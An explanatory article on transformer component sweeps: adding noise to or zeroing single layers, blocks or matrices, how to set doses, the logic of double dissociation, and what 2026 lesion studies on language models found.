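# Adding noise to one transformer component at a time: how layer and attention-block sweeps work, and when they show where a capability lies

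## What a component sweep is and what it is meant to show

A component sweep is an experiment to find which parts of a language model a capability depends on. The experimenter adds random noise to the weights (the numbers set by training) of one part, tests what the model can still do, restores the original weights, and moves on to the next part. The experimenter then uses the test scores for each damaged part to try to infer where damage matters and for which tasks. The idea comes from neurologists, who for more than a century have inferred what brain regions do from what patients lose when a stroke or an operation destroys those regions.

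People who work on AI safety would like to know which parts of a model its behaviours depend on. If a model's tendency to mislead its users depended on a few identifiable parts, researchers could look for the tendency in those parts, monitor them while the model runs, or edit their weights and leave the rest alone. A sweep is an easy first screen for such parts because it needs only the weights and a test, and no theory of what any part computes.

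### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, ran a sweep on LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes pictures as well as text. Its language part has 40 layers and uses vectors of 5,120 numbers.

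A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, so that in "The capital of France is" the last position can draw on the word "France". The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so the vector is a running total of what all the blocks so far have contributed, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Before each block comes a normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size so that the block receives numbers of a steady magnitude however large the total has grown. If h is the vector that enters the layer, then

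h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (The attention block also takes in the vectors of other positions, which the formula leaves out.) Some models depart from this layout, for instance by running the two blocks side by side on the same input, but a sweep works in the same way on them.

Because each block adds its output to the stream, damaging one block leaves everything the earlier blocks wrote available to later blocks. But the damaged block still adds a faulty update, which reaches every block after it. A very large faulty update does extra harm because normalisation then scales down the whole vector, including the useful part.

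Each block consists of a few weight matrices. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged these one at a time in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They describe the attention block's query and key matrices as together shaping which positions a token attends to, and its value and output matrices as shaping what information passes from those positions into the residual stream. The MLP block in the models they used has three matrices, called gate, up and down, and the down matrix writes the block's update.

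A component is whatever part of the model the experimenter damages in one step. It can be a whole layer, an attention block, an MLP block or a single matrix. Yang and colleagues damaged whole layers. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) damaged single experts in one of its models, which has 64 of these small networks in each layer where other models have one MLP block. A claim that "one component" matters can therefore refer to very different fractions of a model.

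### One step of a sweep

The experimenter first tests the intact model as a baseline. Then, for each component in turn, the experimenter saves a copy of its weights, adds noise to the originals, runs the test questions through the damaged model, records the score and restores the saved weights. If the weights weren't restored, the damage would accumulate, and the fortieth score would come from a model with forty damaged layers. How much noise to add, and what kind, is a separate question. Some researchers, including Roll and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, set weights or outputs to zero instead of adding noise, but the logic of taking one component at a time is the same.

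Wang and colleagues measure the effect on each task by subtracting the intact model's accuracy from its accuracy with one unit disabled. A negative number means that the model does worse without the unit, which they take as a sign that the unit contributes to the task.

Yang and colleagues ran a full-scale sweep on LLaVA. They asked the model to name the 175 pictures in a standard clinical naming test and kept the 158 that it named correctly when intact, so that later errors would come from the damage. In each condition, they multiplied weights in one layer by random factors and left the other 39 layers and the image-processing part of the model unchanged. They varied the strength of the noise and the share of the layer that received it, which made 4,000 conditions across the 40 layers, and repeated each condition with 50 random draws. Averaged over the settings, accuracy was 20.2% with noise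 in the first layer and 71.9% with noise in the last.

Those two figures show that picture naming suffers more from damage at the bottom of the stack than at the top. But damage to the first layer might ruin every task, not just naming. To distinguish a component that one task needs from one that every task needs, the experimenter has to test the damaged model on at least two tasks.

The table below is an invented example. A model answers 200 questions about capital cities and solves 200 two-digit additions, first intact and then with noise added to one of four components at a time.

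| Component with noise | Capital cities, % correct | Addition, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 96 | 92 |
| MLP block, layer 22 | 95 | 92 |
| Attention block, layer 3 | 21 | 14 |
| MLP block, layer 8 | 41 | 90 |
| Attention block, layer 17 | 94 | 47 |

Noise in the MLP block of layer 22 has almost no effect. The model answers two fewer of 200 capitals questions correctly and loses none on addition. Perhaps neither task uses this block, or the noise was too weak to disturb it. Noise in the attention block of layer 3 hurts both tasks badly. Both seem to need the block, but we learn little about either task from this, because a block that helps the model read the question at all would give the same result. Noise in the MLP block of layer 8 lowers the capitals score by 55 points and leaves addition almost unchanged. People who run sweeps hope to find rows like this. Noise in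 the attention block of layer 17 does the reverse and lowers the addition score by 45 points and the capitals score by two.

### Dissociation and the lesion logic

Two capabilities dissociate when a perturbation lowers one much more than the other. The layer 8 row alone shows a single dissociation. Together, the layer 8 and layer 17 rows show a double dissociation, because the perturbation in the layer 17 row lowers the other capability much more.

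Both terms, and the reasoning behind them, come from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects the mind. Researchers infer what a damaged region does from what the patient can no longer do. After surgeons removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from a patient known as H.M., he could not commit new events to long-term memory, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus, which lies in that region, has a crucial role in forming new memories. The inference is more specific when the damage spares some abilities. If damage at one place impairs capability B but not capability A, then B depends on something there that A does not depend on. A sweep applies this reasoning, called lesion logic, to each component in turn.

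A component sweep is attractive because it seems to provide causal evidence. A brain scan can show that a region is active during a task, and a probe of a model's internal vectors can show that information is present. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* that such evidence is correlational and cannot show whether the task needs the region, whereas damage shows which computations fail when the region is gone.

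A single dissociation may only show that one ability is more easily damaged than another, which is why the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked for a double dissociation when he introduced the term in 1955. The philosopher Davies reconstructs his argument in *Double Dissociation*. Teuber's example was damage to the temporal lobes, which impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, sight may depend on the temporal lobes in a way that touch does not. But both abilities may depend on them, with sight being more vulnerable. Teuber therefore wanted a second group of patients, with damage elsewhere, who had lost touch discrimination and kept visual discrimination. If sight were merely the more fragile ability, it should have failed in those patients too.

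The same argument applies to the invented table. With only the layer 8 row, a sceptic can say that recalling capitals is fragile and that any moderate damage would impair it before addition. That objection is hard to maintain given the layer 17 row, where addition is the task that fails. Teuber called double dissociation "conclusive proof" of specificity, which was too strong. On Davies's account, it supports separate mechanisms as the best explanation of the pattern, though others remain possible.

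In one respect, a sweep is a better experiment than a study of patients with brain damage. The experimenter damages one component at a time in the same model, has the model's scores from before the damage, and leaves all the other weights unchanged. A patient has a lesion that nobody chose, and there is usually no record of how well the patient would have done on the test before the injury. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls such studies quasi-experimental for this kind of reason. Researchers who compare two patients also have to assume that the two minds had the same architecture before the injuries, an assumption that Davies lists among the foundations of the field.

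The word "dissociation" has a second use in recent work on language models. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) uses "computational architectural dissociation" to mean that some kinds of naming error occur on the same pictures in a noised model as in people with aphasia (language loss after brain damage), while other kinds do not. The term describes how well the model matches patients on each kind of error, not whether damage to a component removed one of the model's capabilities and spared another.

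### From a score to a location

Many readers want a sweep to support a localisation claim, and some authors offer one. This is a claim that a named component carries out or stores a capability, such as "The MLP block of layer 8 stores the capital cities." Davies finds two questions in Teuber's discussion that such a claim combines: whether only this region is involved in the capability, and whether the region is involved in nothing else. A table with two tasks provides very little evidence on the second question, since the layer 8 block might matter just as much for French verbs or chess, which nobody tested.

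Between the table and the claim lie three inferences, and any of them can fail while the other two hold.

*From score to capability.* The table lists test scores, which don't always reflect the capability being tested. A noised model may still produce the right capital but in a form that the marking program rejects, so the score falls although the capability is intact. A score can also hold steady while the model gets worse. Fridriksson and colleagues cite studies in which models kept their scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, after losing 40% of their layers, although their predictions of ordinary text got worse as more layers were removed. They write that either those layers contributed nothing to language understanding or MMLU does not measure it.

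*From capability loss to dependence on the component.* Even if the noised model really can no longer recall the capitals, the intact model may not use the layer 8 block to recall them. A noised block also writes numbers into the residual stream that no block wrote there during training. These numbers may make later blocks fail, whether or not those blocks needed the original contribution. Zeroing raises a related worry, since it too can put a model into states unlike any that occurred in training. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their lesion results as a "controlled stress test of model behavior", not as evidence of a component's normal function in isolation.

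A lesion can show that capability B depends on something at the damaged place, but this is weaker than showing that B is located there. Teuber took this difficulty from Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, which Davies quotes. Only injury to the area striata, one part of the cortex, abolished the rats' habit of telling bright from dark. Destroying the area striata also abolished their habit of running a maze, but so did destroying any other area of the cortex of equal size. An experimenter who had damaged only the area striata would have seen both habits disappear and could not have known that the maze habit depended on the whole cortex.

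Neuropsychologists have often studied lesions without inferring where a function is located. *From Action to Cognition* argues that the main contribution of lesion studies was to break cognition down into its sub-functions, and that many authors did not much care exactly where the lesion was. Davies likewise notes that cognitive neuropsychologists now use the term "double dissociation" without Teuber's requirement that the two lesions be in different places. Somebody who wants to edit a model does need to know the location. If knowledge of capital cities is spread over ten blocks and layer 8 merely passes it on, an edit to layer 8 may suppress the answers in the test but leave the knowledge intact.

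## Choosing the noise, the dose and the components

Running a sweep involves choosing which parts of the model to damage, how to damage them and by how much. The amount is the dose, for example the standard deviation of the noise relative to that of the weights. A poorly chosen dose can invalidate the comparison. If noise in one block does ten times as much harm as noise in another, the first will look more important on every task, whatever the two blocks do.

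### The steps of a sweep

With weight noise, a sweep runs as follows.

1. List the components and the exact weight matrices that belong to each.
2. Choose the type of noise, a grid of doses and a set of seeds. (A seed is a number that fixes the computer's random draw, so that anyone can produce the same noise again.)
3. Fix the test questions, the prompts and the marking rule. Run the intact model on all the questions and store its answers, along with its exact output numbers on a few probe prompts.
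4. Save a copy of the first component's weights.
5. For one dose and one seed, compute the noised weights from the saved copy and load them into the model.
6. Run every test question and store the full answers as well as the marks.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for the other doses and seeds.
8. Load the saved weights back. Confirm that they match the originals bit for bit and that the model reproduces its stored outputs on the probe prompts.
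9. Go on to the next component.

Step 5 starts from the saved copy each time because subtracting the noise would not restore the weights exactly. The computer rounds the sum of a weight and its noise when storing it, and the common format bfloat16 keeps only between two and three significant digits. If the noise on a weight is a thousandth of the weight's value, bfloat16 rounds the sum back to the original weight, so an experimenter who uses small doses should check that the weights have changed.

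Differences in hardware and software can alter the results too. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, ran all conditions of a model on the same machine and software so that they could reproduce the damaged weights exactly. For part of their study they also required the model's loss on a fixed probe to match the archived value within 0.1%. (Loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better.)

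It helps to use the same random numbers at every dose and scale them up, so that only the strength of the noise changes along each seed's curve of scores.

A first pass over whole layers or blocks takes little compute, and the experimenter can then split up the ones that matter. In a large model, disrupting a very small component can have no detectable effect. When Roll and colleagues zeroed weights in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, they detected no symptoms, and the damage showed clearly only when they zeroed weights in several layers at once. The experimenter should also decide whether to add noise to the small sets of parameters outside the weight matrices. Yang and colleagues added noise to the normalisation parameters as well, whereas Wang and Bagci changed only the weight matrices.

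Suppose a model has 32 layers and the experimenter treats each attention block and each MLP block as a component, giving 64 components. With four doses and five seeds, the sweep produces 64 × 4 × 5 = 1,280 damaged models. If each answers 200 questions about capitals and 200 additions, the sweep needs 512,000 answers, plus 400 from the intact model. A one-token answer takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the model. Eight-token answers would bring the total to about 4.1 million passes. If the hardware can process 50 questions together, the 512,000 passes become 10,240 batched passes. A sweep over single matrices, with seven in each layer, would need three and a half times as many passes.

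### Additive and multiplicative noise

Additive noise adds a random number to each weight:

W′ = W + r · s(W) · E

Here W is the matrix, s(W) is the standard deviation of its entries, r is the dose, and E is a matrix of the same shape whose entries are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Wang and Bagci used this form, though they added noise to every matrix of the model at once. The noise is scaled by s(W) because matrices differ in the typical size of their weights, and noise of a fixed size would overwhelm the weights in one matrix and barely change those in another.

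How large an error does a given r produce? Let the matrix turn an input x of n numbers into an output Wx of m numbers. The error in the output is r · s(W) · Ex. Each entry of Ex is a sum of n independent draws, weighted by the entries of x, and has variance ‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The expected squared length of the error is therefore

r² · s(W)² · m · ‖x‖²

For the clean output, assume a generic input, one that points in a random direction unrelated to W. The expected squared length of Wx is then ‖x‖²/n times the sum of all the squared weights. Weights usually average close to zero, so that sum is about m · n · s(W)², and the expected squared length of the output comes to

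s(W)² · m · ‖x‖²

Dividing the first expression by the second and taking the square root gives r. At r = 0.1, the error is about a tenth as long as the output.

Multiplicative noise scales each weight by a random factor:

w′ = w(1 + e)

where e is a normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. One entry of the output is a sum of terms w·x, and its error is a sum of terms w·e·x. The variance of the error is σ² times the sum of the squared terms (w·x)². For a generic input the signs of the terms are unrelated, so the cross-products average out and the expected square of the clean output is also the sum of (w·x)². The relative error is therefore σ. The two kinds of noise differ in where they fall. Multiplicative noise leaves a weight of zero at zero and changes large weights most, while additive noise treats all the weights in a matrix alike.

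Training fits each matrix to the inputs it receives, so real inputs are not generic. Suppose a row has two weights, 0.5 and 0.5, and the input is (4, 4). The two terms reinforce each other to give an output of 4, and multiplicative noise with σ = 0.2 causes an error of about 0.57, or 14%. If the second weight is −0.4 instead, the terms nearly cancel to give an output of 0.4, and the error of about 0.51 is larger than the output itself. A matrix that strongly amplifies its usual inputs will therefore have a smaller relative error than r or σ suggests, and one that works by cancellation will have a larger one. Weight noise also stays fixed while the model runs. If the vectors at all token positions share a large common part, the noise produces the same error from that part at every position, and so acts partly like a constant offset.

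In the LLaVA picture-naming sweep, Yang and colleagues used σ from 1.1 to 2.0. By the formula, the typical noise on a weight exceeds the weight itself even at σ = 1.1. A weight changes sign whenever e falls below −1, which happens for 18% of the perturbed weights at σ = 1.1 and 31% at σ = 2.0. The noise went into 10% to 100% of a layer's units. If a share f of the weights receives noise, the relative error of the whole output is about σ√f, so their grid runs from roughly 0.35 to 2. Naming accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points at the mild end and to between 10% and 25% at the severe end.

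They chose this noise partly because it lowers the weights' signal-to-noise ratio while preserving their statistical structure, but at these doses it preserves that structure only loosely. The mean square of the weights grows by a factor of 1 + σ², which is 2.2 at the lowest σ and 5 at the highest, so the noised matrix also produces much larger outputs. These larger outputs may cause part of the damage.

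### Other ways to damage a component

| Perturbation | Useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | Graded damage to any component | Results vary with the random draw, and strong noise enlarges the component's output |
| Zeroing weights or outputs | Asking whether the model can do without the component | Zero may be an unusual value for an output |
| Replacing outputs by their mean | Removing what varies between inputs while keeping a typical output | The experimenter needs a reference set of texts, and the mean depends on it |
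| Replacing outputs by those from another input | Testing whether the information about this particular input matters | The component supplies wrong information instead of none |
| Removing a layer | A quick, repeatable check on whole layers | It has no dose and cannot separate attention from MLP |
| Activation noise | Setting the size of the error directly at a chosen point | It usually changes at every token, so it does not mimic lasting damage to the weights |

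Zeroing can also be graded by setting only some of a matrix's weights to zero. Roll and colleagues zeroed a random share s of the weights, with s at 25, 50, 75 or 100%. By the same calculation as above, the relative error for a generic input is about √s, which is 0.5 when a quarter of the weights are zeroed and 1 when all of them are, whereas the relative error from added noise has no upper limit. They did not rescale the remaining weights. Scaling them up would have kept the average output the same size, as is usual when random zeroing is used in training, but it would also have amplified the weights that the lesion was meant to leave unchanged.

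The choice of replacement value can matter a lot. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama disabled randomly chosen attention neurons, the individual numbers that enter an attention block's output matrix. They set each neuron to zero, to its mean, to its most common value (peak ablation) or to the value it took on an unrelated random input. Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly when intact. With half the neurons disabled, it predicted 51.3% correctly with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean, 48.0% with zero and only 18 to 27% with values from random inputs. The methods ranked in the same order in OPT 1.3B. In ViT, an image classifier, zero, mean and peak ablation hardly differed. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zeroing did more harm than peak ablation when half the neurons were disabled, but less when 90%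 were.

Every method in that experiment removes the same information from the same neurons, so the gap of more than 20 points in Mistral must come from the replacement values. These values can push later layers outside their usual range, as the faulty update of a noised block can. Pochinkov and colleagues call this adding noise. Values from random inputs seem to add a lot of it, at least when the inputs are random characters and tokens, as they were here. Researchers who study a single task usually take the values from a closely matched prompt, which should disturb the model less.

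The choice between zero and the mean matters less for weights than for outputs, because most weights already average close to zero. Roll and colleagues checked this in one model and found that replacing weights with the mean of the whole matrix disturbed the next-token probabilities almost exactly as much as zeroing them. The generated text depended more on the method. On a scale built from features such as length and repetition, switching methods moved the average condition by 1.37 units, more than the 1.16 units between lesions of the key matrix and lesions of the MLP matrices. Anyone drawing conclusions from the style of a damaged model's text should therefore repeat the sweep with a second method.

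### Why the same dose does different damage

Using the same r for every matrix gives each one the same relative error on a generic input, but the damage to the model's answers also depends on many other factors.

An MLP block commonly has about twice as many weights as an attention block, so the same r adds more total noise to it. Noising a whole block is also a stronger intervention than noising one matrix at the same r, because the block passes its input through several matrices in turn. If noise of dose r enters both the value matrix and the output matrix, the relative error after the two is about 1.4r when r is small.

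The error then enters the residual stream, where its effect depends on the length of the stream's vector. With r = 0.5, the error is 5% as long as that vector if the block's update is a tenth as long as the vector, and 50% if the two are equally long. The vector typically grows with depth (exponentially, according to Pochinkov and colleagues), so an error of a given length is a smaller fraction of it in a late layer than in an early one. The normalisation step before the next block preserves these proportions.

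Later blocks can enlarge the error or shrink it. The simplest case is a network with two matrices and nothing nonlinear, where an input x passes through A and then B. *Not all solutions are created equal* works out the expected squared error for this case, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives, for noise of variance σ₁² in the entries of A,

σ₁² · ‖B‖² · ‖x‖²

where ‖B‖² is the sum of B's squared weights. Doubling every weight in B makes the harm from noise in A four times as large, although nobody has touched A. A transformer is far more complicated, but damage in an early layer likewise passes through every later one. Part of the difference between early and late layers in a sweep may reflect this longer path and have nothing to do with what the layers compute.

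The closeness of the damaged weights to the originals is a poor guide to how much the damage harms the model. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which weights were replaced with a regression's predictions of them. The predictions explained more than 90% of the variance in the MLP gate matrices. Yet replacing one layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%, and replacing nine or more of the 30 layers raised it more than 4,000-fold.

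### Two perturbations of equal size

One could try to solve the problem by making every perturbation equally large in the residual stream. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested what happens then. They worked with Pythia-410M, a small language model with 24 layers, and perturbed its token vectors directly, leaving the weights alone. They perturbed a vector h either by changing its length and keeping its direction, or by rotating it and keeping its length. In both cases they fixed the distance δ between the old vector and the new one. For the change of length this means multiplying h by

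α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

and for the rotation, towards a random perpendicular direction, it means an angle of

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

Vectors in the layers used typically had lengths of 15 to 25. For a vector of length 20 and δ = 5, the first method multiplies it by 0.75 or 1.25, and the second rotates it by about 14 degrees.

They applied the perturbations at every token position in layers 8 to 15, with five seeds. They measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences. They also tested subject-verb agreement on 200 pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", counting how often the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. The intact model had a loss of 4.1 and scored 89.5% on the pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

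| Distance δ | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, direction changed | Agreement, length changed | Agreement, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Rotation harmed the prediction of ordinary text far more than changing the length did, by a factor of about 43 at δ = 1, but changing the length harmed agreement more. Equal displacements at the same place therefore produced a double dissociation. A sweep that measured only loss would have ranked the two perturbations in the opposite order from a sweep that measured only agreement.

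The displacements did not stay equal. At δ = 5, by the final layer the rotated vectors were 123.8 from their clean versions and the rescaled ones 38.9, a ratio of 3.18. Vardhan and Teja describe this as amplification by factors of 24.8 and 7.8. But these factors don't measure amplification alone. The model received a new perturbation in each of eight layers, and eight displacements of 5 can add up to 40 without any amplification. At layer 15, where the perturbations end, the distances were 35.9 and 12.7, so nearly all of the threefold gap was already present. From that layer to the last, the distances grew by similar factors, about 3.4 and 3.1.

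To find out how the harm spreads, they reran the perturbed model with some of its internal values restored from the clean run. Restoring the outputs of the attention blocks undid 28.4% of the extra loss from rotation and 15.2% of that from changes in length. Restoring the outputs of the normalisation steps undid 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. This fits their account that rotation misdirects attention and that changes in length act partly through normalisation, although each route explains less than a third of the extra loss.

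The pattern held only partly in other models. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, the loss result was stronger and the attention result had the same direction. In OPT-1.3B the loss result held, but restoring attention helped more after changes of length (34.4%) than after rotation (27.0%). In TinyLlama-1.1B the loss result reversed, and at small distances changes of length did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suggest this is because TinyLlama uses a different kind of normalisation, RMSNorm. That is hard to judge from one model, which also differs from Pythia in other ways. The reversal is also surprising, because both kinds of normalisation cancel a pure change of length before the next block uses the vector.

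Random weight noise acts more like a rotation than a rescaling. In 1,024 dimensions, a random error is almost entirely perpendicular to the original vector, with on average about 1/32 of its length along it. Zeroing a block, by contrast, removes an update that may well lie along that vector. Noise and zeroing can therefore do different damage even when they move the residual stream equally far. Which of the two does more damage also depends on the model, so the size of the change at the damaged component can't replace a measurement of its effect on the output.

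### Matching the damage

The first remedy is to choose a separate dose for each component so that noise in any of them does the same overall harm. The experimenter picks a target, say a rise of 0.5 in the loss on ordinary text, and tries a range of doses on each component until the loss rises by that much. An early attention block might need r = 0.05 and a late MLP block r = 0.8. The experimenter then runs the tasks at these doses. If noise in one component harms capitals more than addition, it does so while raising the loss on ordinary text by the same amount as noise in the others.

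The texts and seeds for calibration should differ from those of the final test. Wang and Bagci did something similar for whole-model damage. On separate questions and with separate seeds, they found the doses at which the average score fell to 95% of its intact value, then 85%, and so on down to 8%. (They first corrected the scores for guessing.)

Roll and colleagues applied the lesions first, then matched them by KL divergence, which is zero when the damaged model gives the same next-token probabilities as the intact one and grows as the probabilities diverge. They paired each MLP lesion with the attention lesion in the same model and layer that had the closest KL divergence. The 96 pairs, from two models of about a billion parameters, still differed by a median of 28.3 percentage points in their profiles of 21 language symptoms. When the pairs were also matched on the change in the final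 layer's vector, the median was 27.2 points. So unequal doses, at least by these two measures, do not seem to explain the difference. But some of the difference comes from the random choice of mask. In a smaller check on one model, a new random mask for the same component changed the profile by 13.5 points on average, compared with 17.3 points between key-matrix and MLP lesions. The KL measure also covers only the next token after the prompt, so it may miss differences that develop over a longer answer.

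The second remedy is to compare whole dose-response curves. Two components matched at one dose may not match at another, because harm can grow at different rates. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026), a study of models that run with low-precision numbers, includes a test of this kind on three small models, measuring their loss under activation noise. Noise at the input of the attention output matrices raised the loss almost in proportion to the dose, while noise at the input of the MLP down matrices raised it more than proportionally. The ratio between the two effects therefore depends on the dose at which they are compared.

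One way to avoid the units of dose altogether is to plot one task's score against the other's as the dose rises. If two components trace the same line, the second only does more or less of what the first does. A component that affects one task specifically will trace a different line. Wang and Bagci give a formula for this idea:

c(d) ≈ exp(−n · h(d))

Here c(d) is the score at dose d, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and the intact model as 1. The damage strength h(d) is the same for all tasks, and n is the fragility of a given task. If capitals have twice the n of addition, they score 0.64 when addition scores 0.8, and 0.25 when addition scores 0.5. The gap between the two scores changes with the dose but the ratio of the fragilities does not, so the ratio is the quantity to compare across components. The formula fitted well when noise was spread over the whole model, but it may not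 fit damage to a single component, so an experimenter should check the curves before relying on a fitted ratio.

Calibrating noise by overall loss erases the differences in how much each component matters to the model as a whole, so the report should also include the uncalibrated curves. It also gives very strong noise to components that matter little for ordinary text. If noise in such a block ruins a task, the task may have failed because the noisy update was so large, not because it needed what the block supplied. A block that every task depends on gets only weak noise, which may be too weak to reveal a narrow capability that also depends on it.

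Different kinds of damage can raise the average loss by the same amount. A rise of 0.5 can mean a slightly worse prediction at every token, or a rise of 10 at one token in twenty and none at the others. The second kind might ruin every answer to one type of question and leave the rest of the model's text almost unchanged.

Finally, the experimenter should calibrate doses on unrelated text, because calibrating on the tasks being compared forces a trade-off between their scores. Suppose each dose is set so that capitals and addition average 50% of their intact scores. Any component that leaves capitals at 30% must then leave addition at 70%, so chance variation alone will make some components seem more important for capitals and others for addition.

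## What published sweeps have found

Three groups published lesion studies of language models in 2026, all with tests drawn from aphasia research. These tests record the kinds of errors a speaker makes as well as the number. This makes them useful for sweeps, because damaging a component that only one ability depends on should produce a recognisable mix of errors.

| Study | Models | Damage | Test |
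|---|---|---|---|
| Roll and colleagues | Five models of about 1 billion parameters | Zeroing 25–100% of one weight matrix in one layer | 20 prompts; another model marks the answers for 21 symptoms |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | Multiplicative noise in one layer | Naming 175 pictures; a classifier sorts the answers into eight types |
| Wang and colleagues | OLMoE, which has many small experts, and OLMo, which has ordinary MLP blocks | Zeroing or scrambling up to 2% of the MLP units | Sentence pairs that test grammar; a clinical aphasia score |

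The Yang study in this table is *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, a later paper on the LLaVA picture-naming sweep. All three groups tested only language, so any dissociation they report is between kinds of language error, not between unrelated capabilities such as arithmetic and the recall of facts.

### Where damage hurts most

Roll and colleagues covered the most components. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3. They damaged each of the seven weight matrices in every layer, one at a time and at four strengths, for 2,528 lesions in total. They then gave the damaged models tasks such as describing a happy childhood memory or repeating the word "catastrophe", and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the answers.

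Most of these lesions seem to have done little. For the prompts that ask for a few sentences of text, Roll and colleagues also report symptom rates for the intact models. The symptom group covering repetition loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers had an average rate of 33.4% after damage and 32.3% without it. Symptoms of disturbed meaning averaged 4.3% after damage and 4.4% without it. Fluency symptoms, such as false starts, showed the clearest change, rising from 0.0% to 1.3%. Much of what the test counts as a symptom is how small models normally write. Models with instruction tuning had 81% fewer symptoms than those without it.

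These flat averages hid a few disastrous lesions. Zeroing the gate matrix in Gemma's first layer made the model repeat the word "the" over and over when describing a scene. Early layers mattered most, and lesions beyond about 70% of the model's depth had almost no effect on any symptom.

In a smaller test, Roll and colleagues zeroed 75% of the key, gate or up matrix in layer 7, 18 or 28 of Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion parameters, and tested it on 70 items about syntax and meaning. Only one of the nine lesions did serious harm. Damage to the gate matrix in layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 points on syntax and 30 points on meaning. Averaged over the three layers, the losses from gate damage were 17.5 and 10 points, exactly a third as large, so gate damage in layers 18 and 28 caused no net loss. Damage to the key and up matrices left the scores near the baseline.

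In LLaVA, the effect of noise declines more gradually with depth. In the later paper, Yang and colleagues found that with noise in the first six layers, the model gave no usable answer for about 55% of the pictures. With noise in the last layer, the figure was about 5%. Their noise was very strong, and may also have disrupted layers that would tolerate milder noise.

Researchers had already seen this unevenness in image classifiers. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset one layer of a trained network at a time to its values from before training. Resetting some layers made no difference, while resetting others reduced the network's accuracy to chance. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues found that removing a single weight from Llama 7B, in the MLP down-projection matrix of an early layer, destroyed the model's ability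 to produce sensible text. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm.

A super weight can make the results of a sweep depend on luck. A random mask that zeroes 25% of the down matrix has a one in four chance of removing the super weight. Across many such masks, the component's scores would fall into two groups, one near normal and one near zero, but an experimenter who used a single mask would see only one of them. Roll and colleagues used a single mask for each partial lesion in their main sweep.

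These results support the rough rule that adding noise to most components does little harm, but adding it to a few, which tend to be early in the model, harms every task. An experimenter can therefore expect rows like the one for layer 3's attention block in the invented table, where performance on both tasks collapses.

### Attention damage and MLP damage

Roll and colleagues' main claim is that damaging attention matrices produces a different mixture of symptoms from damaging MLP matrices. The two kinds of damage caused symptoms about equally often, with at least one appearing in 59.4% of answers after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. To compare the mixtures, they calculated the Euclidean distance between the rates of the 21 symptoms after each kind of lesion, always matching lesions by strength, layer and model. The distance was 3.73 percentage points (95% interval 2.45 to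 5.66), and it was 8.05 points when they zeroed whole matrices.

That difference is about as large as the effect of increasing a lesion's strength by one step, say from 25% to 50% of the weights, which typically moves the profile by 3.68 points. Roll and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from the symptom profile of one lesion whether the damage was in attention or in the MLP. On models that were not in its training data, its balanced accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is therefore fairly reliable as an average over hundreds of lesions, but almost useless for telling which component was damaged in a particular model.

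The earlier comparison of single lesions, matched for their effect on next-token probabilities, gave a much larger distance of 28.3 points. Individual pairs differ a lot, but not always in the same direction, so most of the differences cancel out in the average.

Some evidence supports dividing the matrices into attention and MLP. Of the 35 ways to split the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, separating the MLP matrices from the attention matrices gave the largest distance. The second-largest, 3.27 points, came from grouping the attention block's output matrix with the three MLP matrices. The difference also had the same direction in all five models. But five models from three families is a small sample, and when Roll and colleagues treated each model as a single observation, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.091).

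The evidence that the two symptom mixtures differ is stronger than the evidence for Roll and colleagues' description of them. Two differences stand out after correction for the number of symptoms tested. Answers with unclear meaning were 2.7 points more frequent after MLP damage than after attention damage, and false starts were 1.0 point more frequent. Roll and colleagues summarize attention damage as disproportionately impairing phonology and fluency, but they count false starts as a fluency symptom, and these were more common after MLP damage.

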